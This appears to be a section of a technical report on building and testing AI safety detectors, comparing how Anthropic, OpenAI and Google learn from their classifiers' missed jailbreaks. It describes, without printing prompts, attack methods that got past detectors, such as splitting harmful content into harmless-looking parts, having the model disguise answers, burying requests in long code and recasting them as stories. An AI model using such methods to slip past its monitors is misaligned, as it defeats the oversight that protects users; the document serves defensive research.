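These experiments retrained the only detector in the system, so any skill it lost was lost to the whole system. In an OR pair, the second detector can safely miss what the first one catches, but its false alarms on ordinary exchanges are a serious problem because those exchanges make up most of its input. Developers should therefore be most reluctant to cut ordinary harmless traffic from the training data.

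### Attackers who change methods

The misses in next month's traffic may differ from the known ones because attackers respond to what the detectors block. Suppose 70 of the 100 misses in the example use a known jailbreak technique, and a second detector catches 95% of these. That leaves 33 or 34 misses. But if 40% of the attackers it blocks switch to a technique neither detector catches, about 27 more harmful exchanges get through, for a total of 60. The second detector still catches 95% of the attacks that use the old technique, but it has reduced the misses by 40% instead of 66%.

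Jailbreak techniques missing from a detector's training can sharply reduce its catch rate. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) tested an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard, which caught 72% of 100 plainly worded harmful prompts. On three types of jailbreak that its training had not covered, it caught 50%, 20% and 12%.

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) used 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

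The researchers then retrained the detector every week on its own verdicts, treating each one as a correct label. This reduced the miss rate from 4% to 0.3%, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and worked as well as having people label everything. The method succeeded because jailbreaks changed slowly. Most new ones resembled older ones closely enough for the current detector to flag them, and the next version could then learn from them. The method fails on a completely new kind of attack, because the detector passes it and retraining then adds it to the data as a harmless example.

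To find such attacks, Piet and colleagues built a second system that does not depend on the detector's score. It checks whether a suspected jailbreak also gets a chatbot to answer other questions already known to be harmful. At a 1% false-alarm rate, this system missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, compared with 0.2% for the weekly detector, but it found some new kinds that the weekly detector had missed. They suggest using it to flag possible threats for human analysts. They assume that attackers do not know about the detector or try to evade it, so a determined attacker could make the miss rate rise faster than it did in their data.

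Searching for unusual prompts is another way to find new attacks, but some new harms look ordinary. *AdaptiveGuard* retrains a detector on prompts that differ from its training data. When Ming and colleagues tested this method, misinformation about territory never triggered it because such misinformation reads like normal text, and the method's F1 score on these prompts was 18.8.

### Repeated rounds of adversarial data

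If attackers adapt to each new detector, a developer can try to stay ahead by paying people to attack every version and training the next one on what they find. Emily Dinan and colleagues at Facebook did this in a 2019 project called Build it Break it Fix it. Over three rounds, crowdworkers wrote offensive messages that they expected a detector to miss, and the researchers retrained it on the ones it missed. The final detector was considerably harder to fool. In 2021, Bertie Vidgen and colleagues ran four rounds for Learning from the Worst and collected about 40,000 hateful and harmless texts. Annotators found the later versions harder to trick, and those versions also did better on HateCheck, a separate set of tests. Both projects retrained one model on its growing collection of examples.

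In 2022, Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, trained a detector to block story continuations in which someone gets hurt. They wanted it to have no misses that anyone could find. Contractors searched for misses, some of them with a software tool that helped them edit the text, and the researchers retrained the detector on the results. The time needed to find a miss then rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool, and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. Performance on ordinary text did not change. The team later wrote that it had fallen well short of its aim.

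Whether training on adversarial examples helps with ordinary inputs seems to depend on how many rounds the developer runs. In 2021, Divyansh Kaushik and colleagues randomly assigned crowdworkers to write questions either normally or to fool a question-answering model. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial questions but worse on a range of other datasets. In 2022, Eric Wallace and colleagues ran 20 rounds on a task in which a model judges whether a statement follows from a passage. Models trained on the adversarial examples made 26% fewer errors on an expert-written test than models trained on ordinary examples. They argue that one to three rounds correct a few types of error, while many rounds together cover most of what matters in the task. Their study used only a small set of passages, and neither experiment involved safety detectors, which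 face a much wider range of inputs.

More recent work replaces the human attackers with a language model. *DARWIN* (2026) trains one detector continuously on examples from an attack generator that also keeps changing. The detector caught an average of 95.0% of harmful examples across nine benchmarks, more than any other detector in the comparison. The catch rate alone does not show whether the detector learned to recognise attacks or to flag more of everything. As with DuoGuard, the detector learns only from what its generator can write.

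### A test design that holds out whole groups

Most of these problems are invisible in a random split of the known misses, because each test example then has close relatives in the training data. A developer can expose them by keeping related examples together and testing on whole groups that the second detector has never seen:

1. Record the attack family, source, author and date of every known miss. Keep generated variants and near-duplicates in the same group as the original.
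2. Train and test once with a random split of these groups, to have a figure for comparison.
3. Leave out one attack family, train the second detector on the rest, and measure how many misses it catches in that family. Do this for every family, then for every source and every red-teamer.
4. Train on the misses found before a certain date and test on those found later.
5. In every test, set the threshold to give the same false-alarm rate on harmless traffic that the first detector passed. Report false alarms separately on harmless text from sources outside the training data.
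6. After deployment, take a fresh random sample of the traffic that both detectors passed, and measure the misses in it before using any of them for training.

Holding out one dataset is not enough if the training data still includes another with the same kind of attack. Fomin had two datasets of direct harmful requests. The probe's accuracy on them averaged 71% when one was held out at a time, but fell to 45% when both were held out. For jailbreaks and for injections hidden in other material, holding out the whole category lowered accuracy by only about one point more than holding out single datasets.

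Red-teamers also need to be held out of the training data, because a detector can learn their individual habits. In 2019, Mor Geva and colleagues showed that language models could recognise the most productive writers in three datasets, and often did worse on examples from writers who were absent from the training data. Anthropic held out red-teamers when it compared its probe with external detectors.

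Groups also determine how precise the results are. Suppose a developer tests on 6,000 attacks, made by generating 1,000 variants of each of six originals. If n is the number of test examples, m the number in each group and ρ the correlation between results within a group, the number of independent examples is effectively:

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, the 6,000 attacks provide about as much information as 12 independent ones. The test can measure precisely how well the second detector handles those six families, but gives only a rough idea of how it would handle a seventh. Finding more families would improve the estimate far more than generating more variants.

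A fresh audit is the only one of these tests that can include kinds of miss nobody has thought of, but a small one provides little evidence. If a reviewer reads 10,000 random exchanges and finds no misses, the 95% upper confidence bound on the miss rate is still 3 in 10,000. In the example, the passed traffic had about 1 miss in 10,000 before the developer added the second detector, so a clean audit of this size would be unsurprising even if the second detector did nothing. Sampling suspicious exchanges more heavily makes the audit more informative.

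Held-out tests help predict ordinary performance, though they don't replace attacks on the assembled pair. Suppose the second detector catches 50% of new misses from families it trained on and 10% from other families. If 60 of the 100 misses in the example belong to families it trained on, it should catch about 34 in total. If only 20 do, it should catch about 18. Lowering the first detector's threshold to give the same number of extra false alarms would catch 15, so in the second case the developer would be running another model on 989,110 exchanges to catch three more misses.

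## How production systems use the errors of earlier detectors

Anthropic has described four successive versions of the system that guards its chatbot and some of the attacks that the earliest version missed. OpenAI and Google have published less about theirs. All three companies use known errors mostly to redesign, retrain or test their detectors, and none describes a second detector trained on the first one's misses.

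### Anthropic's change from two detectors to one

Constitutional Classifiers, the 2025 system, had one detector for requests and another for answers. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the 2025 system cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4% and increased computing costs by 23.7%.

Further testing at Anthropic found two kinds of attack that got past the earlier detector. In one, attackers spread the harmful content across parts that looked harmless. In the other, they got the model to disguise its answer, sometimes so well that the answer made no sense without the request. Cunningham and colleagues found that such attacks also make the model less capable. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and to 32% under another. Because these two scores were so different, the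 researchers worried that attackers could find versions that reduce the model's performance less.

Anthropic replaced the pair with a single exchange detector, which reads the answer together with the request, instead of collecting examples of these attacks and training another detector on them. The researchers found that their ordinary input detector already did this job well, so they used it without special training. Red-teamers found four jailbreaks that worked on every target question against the older pair, after 27 hours of work on average. They found one against the exchange detector, after 100 hours.

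The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reading the request, because the exchange detector also used a larger model than the one that checked answers in the older system. Some of the improvement may come from the larger model, which made the new system 50% more expensive to run.

### The cascade and the probe

To reduce computation, Anthropic put a smaller detector in front of the larger one. The smaller detector was about a third of the size and passed roughly 10% of traffic to the larger one. The researchers set its threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of attacks in their internal red-teaming data, which used earlier attacks without training on them. The cascade needed 5.4 times less computation than the exchange detector, although much of the saving came from a more efficient version of the larger detector. The smaller detector accounted for about 77% of the remaining computation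 because it processed all the traffic.

In the final version, a probe replaced it, used almost no compute, and sent about 5.5% of traffic to the larger detector. The system then combined the two scores, as in the experiment where a probe and an external detector did better together than either alone.

| System | Computing cost, compared with the older pair | Serious breaches per 1,000 attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
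|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output detectors | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One exchange detector | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and larger detector | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The 0.073% in the top row is the refusal rate of a later implementation of the original system's design. The 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported in 2025 is the increase in refusals caused by the original system itself. Anthropic says that refusals fell by 87%, which compares the final system with the 0.38%. Compared with the 0.073%, they fell by about 32%, and the final system refuses more often than the two versions just before it.

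Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious breach and no jailbreak that worked on every target question. This result can't show that the last change made the system more robust, because at the cascade's breach rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 breaches on average, and one or none nearly half the time.

The evidence is better for the change from separate detectors to systems that read whole exchanges. The three whole-exchange systems had 8 serious breaches in 993,000 attempts, less than half the rate of the older pair. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least this large in favour of the new design would occur by chance about 4% of the time. But Anthropic also changed the guarded model, the rewards and half of the target questions, so the campaigns were not equally hard.

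Anthropic therefore responded to the known misses mainly by changing what the detector reads, and the later changes mostly reduced computation. The paper reports no second stage fitted to the first one's errors. The training data probably included some red-teaming attacks, because the researchers tested the probe only on red-teamers whose exchanges they had never trained on. They don't say how many attacks they used or whether any had been misses. For future work, they suggest training on data closer to real traffic and on synthetic examples written to show where the boundary lies.

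### OpenAI's moderation model

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes an older system, OpenAI's moderation model, in which errors fed directly into training. The model flagged sexual, hateful and violent content, harassment and self-harm. The researchers put all of the improvements into this single model, which they retrained repeatedly.

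Only 0.04% of sampled prompts involved self-harm, and 0.017% contained hateful threats. To find more examples of rare harms, the researchers scored a large random sample of real traffic with the latest version of the model. They then had people label some texts chosen at random, some with high scores, and some with scores near 0.5.

In each round of a three-round experiment, Markov and colleagues scored 500,000 texts and selected about 2,000 for labelling. About 40% of the selected texts contained undesired content, compared with 3.4% of texts chosen at random. The model also improved more in every category when it trained on the selected texts than when it trained on random ones. Markov and colleagues kept some randomly chosen texts in the selection so that part of the data would match real traffic, but these texts also provided a small check for undesired content that the model had confidently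 scored as safe.

Before each release, employees tried to find errors that had not shown up in the test data. They found that the model gave high hate scores to text containing a hash sign, probably because many of its hateful training examples were tweets. It also gave high scores to some harmless phrases containing the word "black". The researchers wrote synthetic examples to correct such errors and adjusted the mix of training data.

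The paper's results allow a rough comparison of synthetic examples with real ones. The researchers started with about 90,000 public texts, then added 69,000 curated synthetic ones, and then 60,000 labelled texts from real traffic. The table gives the average precision on real traffic. This measure combines precision and catch rate over all thresholds, and a perfect detector scores 1.

| Category | Public texts | With synthetic texts | With real traffic as well |
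|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful content | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Extremely graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |

The real traffic improved results much more in all three categories, but the researchers added it last, so the order may have affected the size of the gains. The result agrees with PIDS-Bench, where curated hard negatives helped little on prompts from other sources. Developers who can label real errors should expect them to help more than invented ones.

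Markov and colleagues also had a routine for finding wrong labels. They split the training data in half, trained a model on each half, and used it to score the other half. Auditors then checked a random sample of the cases where the model disagreed with the label. If more than 30% of the sampled labels were wrong, people relabelled all of the disputed cases. The routine limits how much labelling is needed.

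### OpenAI's two-tier monitors

In the July 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and use other tools, OpenAI described the cascade it uses to guard against biological weapons misuse. The first tier is a fast detector that only decides whether content is about biology. If it is, a slower model reasons about whether it is dangerous. OpenAI set the first tier's threshold to catch at least 95% of biology content, and in testing it caught 96.0%, with a precision of 73.7%.

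The first tier can have such low precision because its flags only send content to the second tier. As in Anthropic's cascade, the second tier can't catch anything the first doesn't send it.

OpenAI tested the second tier on a difficult set of examples labelled by biology experts. The set included borderline cases and successful jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed. The monitor caught 83.8% of the dangerous content, with 64.7% precision. The system card presents the earlier misses as test examples, which is evidence that OpenAI reuses errors for testing, but not that it trains on them.

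OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published a year later, describes monitors for both biology and cybersecurity. For the two larger models in the family, OpenAI added probes to the first tier, alongside an updated topic detector. If any of these detectors flags content, the second tier reads it. The first tier therefore follows an OR rule, and a probe can catch content that the topic detector missed. The second tier must also flag the content before the system blocks it, so the cascade as a whole follows an AND rule. OpenAI doesn't say whether it trained the probes on the topic detector's misses.

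On a test set of difficult examples, the complete system had the following catch rates.

| | Requests | Answers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

If the overall figure counts an exchange as caught when the system flags either the request or the answer, the errors on requests and answers overlapped heavily in cybersecurity. Checking both caught less than one percentage point more than checking answers alone, whereas independent errors would have given an overall catch rate of about 95%. In biology, checking both helped more, but the overall catch rate was still below the 98.7% that independent errors would have given.

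The system card also gives an example of fixing one attack at a time. OpenAI spent over 700,000 GPU hours searching automatically for jailbreaks that work on many different requests. With the best jailbreak it found, the model could at first solve 10.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, without being blocked. After further changes, that fell to 0%.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the safeguards in several rounds while OpenAI fixed the problems the institute reported. In every round, the institute found new jailbreaks that worked across many cybersecurity requests, often within hours. OpenAI says it worked to fix those specific jailbreaks, but the institute expects more testing to find similar ones. The institute could see the second tier's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy, which real attackers can't. Even so, its results show why a fall from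 10% to 0% on one attack is weak evidence of how well the safeguards will stop the next one.

### Google's probes for Gemini

Google's probes for Gemini detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Harmless requests in this field can closely resemble attacks, so Kramár and colleagues included hard negatives in the training data, such as questions about past security incidents and requests to check code for weaknesses. Cybersecurity experts collected and labelled these examples, choosing them because they resemble attacks, not because a detector had flagged them.

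The researchers set the probe's threshold by minimising a weighted average of its error rates. False alarms on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, misses 5, and false alarms on hard negatives 2. The probe they selected flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding requests and 6.7% of short hard negatives. The higher rate on hard negatives matters less because far more users send ordinary requests than ask about attacks.

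A more serious problem appeared with very long inputs. One kind of probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, missed 9% to 10% of short attacks but 88% when the researchers placed harmful requests among large amounts of computer code. They tried two ways of correcting this.

| Probe | Misses on long inputs | False alarms on long inputs | Overall weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, trained on short inputs | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
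| Same probe, trained on long inputs too | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| New design, trained on short inputs | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |

Training on long inputs worked, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The new design averages the scores within every run of ten tokens and uses the highest average, so a long stretch of harmless code can't dilute the score of a short harmful passage. It removed nearly as many misses without any long training examples. Like Anthropic, the developers corrected a known kind of miss by changing how the detector processes its input.

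That works when the developer understands why the detector fails. Kramár and colleagues had much less success with disguised requests. When a language model had rewritten attacks as stories, the selected probe still missed 42% of them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. No single design change corrected these misses.

IBM's redesign after deployment is the production case closest to training a second detector on the first one's errors, though its second model learned from newly written examples.

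### Patching, adding, retraining or distilling

A developer who finds a new kind of miss and can't correct it by changing the detector's input has four main options. The times in the table are rough estimates because they depend on the model's size and how much testing it needs.

| Option | Time to deploy | Running cost | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a temporary filter | Hours to days | Very low | Someone has to check for false alarms and remove the filter later |
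| Add a second detector | Days to weeks | Very low for a probe, up to double for a full-sized model | It needs its own tests and threshold, and may need retraining when the first detector changes |
| Retrain the first detector | Days to weeks | Unchanged | There is only one model, but every verdict has to be tested again |
| Distil the pair into one model | Weeks or more | About that of one detector | There is only one model, but the developer has to build the pair first |

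A temporary filter can be a list of text patterns or a small model trained on a few examples. In Rapid Response, both kinds stopped most repeats of a known attack but did worse on variants. Stopping the repeats is often enough to limit the damage while the developer prepares a better defense. Filters become a problem as they accumulate, because each one can keep flagging harmless text long after attackers have abandoned the technique it targets, so the developer should give each filter a removal date.

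If a developer adds a new detector for every new kind of miss, the false alarms add up. Five extra detectors that each flag 0.1% of harmless traffic could together flag up to 0.5%, ten times the total refusal rate of Anthropic's final system. A developer that uses probes also has to train and tune them again whenever it releases a new model. Activations differ between models, so OpenAI trains and tunes its probes separately for each one.

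Retraining works best with a mixture of new misses, old misses and ordinary traffic. Sangfor kept examples from earlier rounds for this reason, and OpenAI developed its moderation model in the same way. Training can be fairly quick; one round for the small detector DuoGuard took about three days. Testing a detector that millions of people depend on may well take longer.

Distilling means training one model to reproduce the output of one or more others. To distil a pair of detectors, the developer runs both on a large amount of traffic and trains a new model to predict their combined score. This doesn't require human labels, and afterwards the developer can switch the pair off.

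Training a new model to match the pair is difficult because the second detector rarely changes the verdict. In the example of a million exchanges, it changes 1,039 verdicts, catching 50 harmful exchanges and raising 989 false alarms. A new model could match the pair on 99.9% of the traffic while learning nothing from the second detector. The developer therefore has to include far more of the exchanges where the verdict changes in the training data than a random sample would contain. People should also label these exchanges first, because otherwise the new model will learn about 20 false alarms for every recovered miss.

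Cunningham and colleagues distilled a single larger detector into a probe by training the probe on the detector's scores. This worked about as well as training it on the original labels. The experiment doesn't show whether one model can retain what a second detector has learned about rare misses.

A developer can also use these options in turn. They can deploy a filter on the day someone finds the missed attack, then include examples of the same attack in the next regular retraining. If the retrained detector catches those attacks with the filter switched off, the developer can remove the filter.

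### Regression sets

A regression set is a collection of earlier errors that the developer runs through every new version before release. It shows whether a change has brought back an error that an earlier version had corrected. The jailbreaks that OpenAI reused to test its biology monitor are an example.

A regression set of only past misses gives a misleading comparison of the old and new detectors. The old detector scores zero on its own misses by definition, so almost any change looks like an improvement. Suppose a new version catches 60 of the 100 misses in the example but misses 70 of the 900 harmful exchanges that the old version caught. The catch rate on the regression set would rise from zero to 60%, even though total misses would rise from 100 to 110. The set should therefore also include harmful exchanges that the old version caught, its false alarms, and some harmless exchanges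 that it passed.

The examples in the regression set also have to be new to the detector. One solution is to divide the variants of each attack between the training data and the regression set. The regression set then tests whether the correction works on other examples of the same attack. Measuring performance on other kinds of attack still requires the tests that hold out whole groups.

### Trial runs on live traffic

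In a trial run, often called a shadow deployment, the new detector scores real traffic and records the results, but only the old detector can block anything. Anthropic ran its final system this way on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 and measured the 0.05% flag rate during that run.

A trial run can measure the flag rate precisely. At a flag rate of 0.05%, a million exchanges produce about 500 flags, enough to estimate the rate to within about 9%. When harm is rare, most flags are false alarms, so the flag rate is a good guide to how many harmless requests the system would refuse.

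The trial run can show whether the new version has fewer misses than the old one, but it can't measure the miss rate, because nobody labels the exchanges that both versions pass. When the two versions agree on an exchange, they are either both right or both wrong, so the developer only has to label the disagreements to find the difference between them. In the example, that means reading 1,039 exchanges, which takes about 17 hours at one minute each.

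Attackers can't react to a detector that doesn't block them, so a trial run doesn't show how they would adapt. Developers still need red-teamers to attack the complete system, and they also need to test the software around the detector. During the red-teaming of Anthropic's 2025 prototype, one report at first looked like a jailbreak that worked on every question. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a bug that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output detector had flagged the answer. Training the detector on that exchange would not have helped, because it had already flagged the answer correctly.

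### Resetting the thresholds

A retrained detector can give different scores to the same exchanges, so the old threshold may produce a different false-alarm rate. The developer has to choose a new threshold after every change. If there are two detectors, the developer sets the first one's threshold before the second's.

The new threshold should come from the service's own traffic where possible, because two systems with the same refusal rate on public conversations can differ by nearly a factor of two in use. Cunningham and colleagues set both the older pair and the exchange detector to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, the public collection. On Anthropic's real traffic, the pair refused 0.073% and the exchange detector 0.038%.

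The exchange detector had fewer breaches than the older pair of detectors and also refused less often on real traffic. A stricter threshold would have increased refusals, so it can't explain the improvement.

### What developers do not disclose

Sharma and colleagues say they left out some details of their method to keep the system secure. OpenAI's card for ChatGPT agent is a public summary of an internal report containing information that might help attackers. This secrecy is reasonable, but it makes it hard to judge how much any company has learned from its detectors' errors.

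The largest gap in the published information is about training data. Sharma and colleagues say their harmless examples came from outside contractors rather than real traffic, so the system's own false alarms did not supply that part of the data. Anthropic doesn't say what share of the training data for its later systems comes from attacks that got through. OpenAI lists the steps it takes after someone reports a jailbreak, including patching its automated systems and deciding whether to retrain a model, but it doesn't say how often it takes each one.

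The published measurements also vary. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI gave both the catch rate and the precision of its monitors. For GPT-5.6, it gave only the monitors' catch rates. OpenAI says its cybersecurity safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as before and can inconvenience harmless users. Without a false-alarm rate, outsiders can't tell how much of that increase came from better detection and how much from a lower threshold. Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini, but their main results come from test sets.

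Outsiders would need two figures to judge a second detector: the share of the first detector's misses that it catches, measured on misses it didn't train on, and the number of false alarms it adds. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google mostly publish results for a single stage or for a whole system, which isn't enough to work these figures out.
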